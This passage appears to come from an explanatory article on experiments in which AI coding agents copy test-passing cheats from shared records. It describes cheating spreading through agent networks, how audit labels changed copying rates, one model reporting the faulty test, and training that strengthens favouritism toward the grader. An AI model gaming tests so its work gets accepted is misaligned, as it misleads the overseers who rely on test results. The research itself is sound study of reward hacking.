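With 168 agents in each group, the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

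These results don't seem to show that the agents' goals changed. The weights were fixed, and having seen an accepted cheat made little difference once a fresh agent took over. In the networks, the cheating stopped altogether when the problem changed, whereas an agent that had come to value cheating would presumably have continued.

"Copied habit" doesn't quite fit either. The agents in the first experiment wrote their own code instead of pasting a teammate's, and 70 per cent cheated on a new problem for which they had seen no cheat. All 84 agents copied a cheat shown as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied one shown as their own earlier work. If they had merely been continuing a pattern, the cheat shown as their own should have influenced them at least as much.

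The label had a large effect. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Cheating also rose from 0 to 14 per cent when agents saw six honest teammates fail, although all the code they could see was honest.

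The agents were probably trying to get their work accepted all along, and the record showed them a way to do it and changed what they took to be allowed. That also fits the 68 per cent who still copied after the audit, because they could still see the method. Models differed, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied such tricks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the difference may not hold between the two companies' models in general.

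Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or a training set. Højmark and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a larger change from training. They applied their method to a version of gpt-oss-120b trained with reinforcement learning to cheat on tests. On a choice of coding style unrelated to cheating, the gap in favour of the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points after the same kind of training and 2 before it. A company that trained its agents each night on whatever the tests had accepted that day could turn an influence that mostly fades when the conversation ends into a lasting tendency to favour the grader's preferences.
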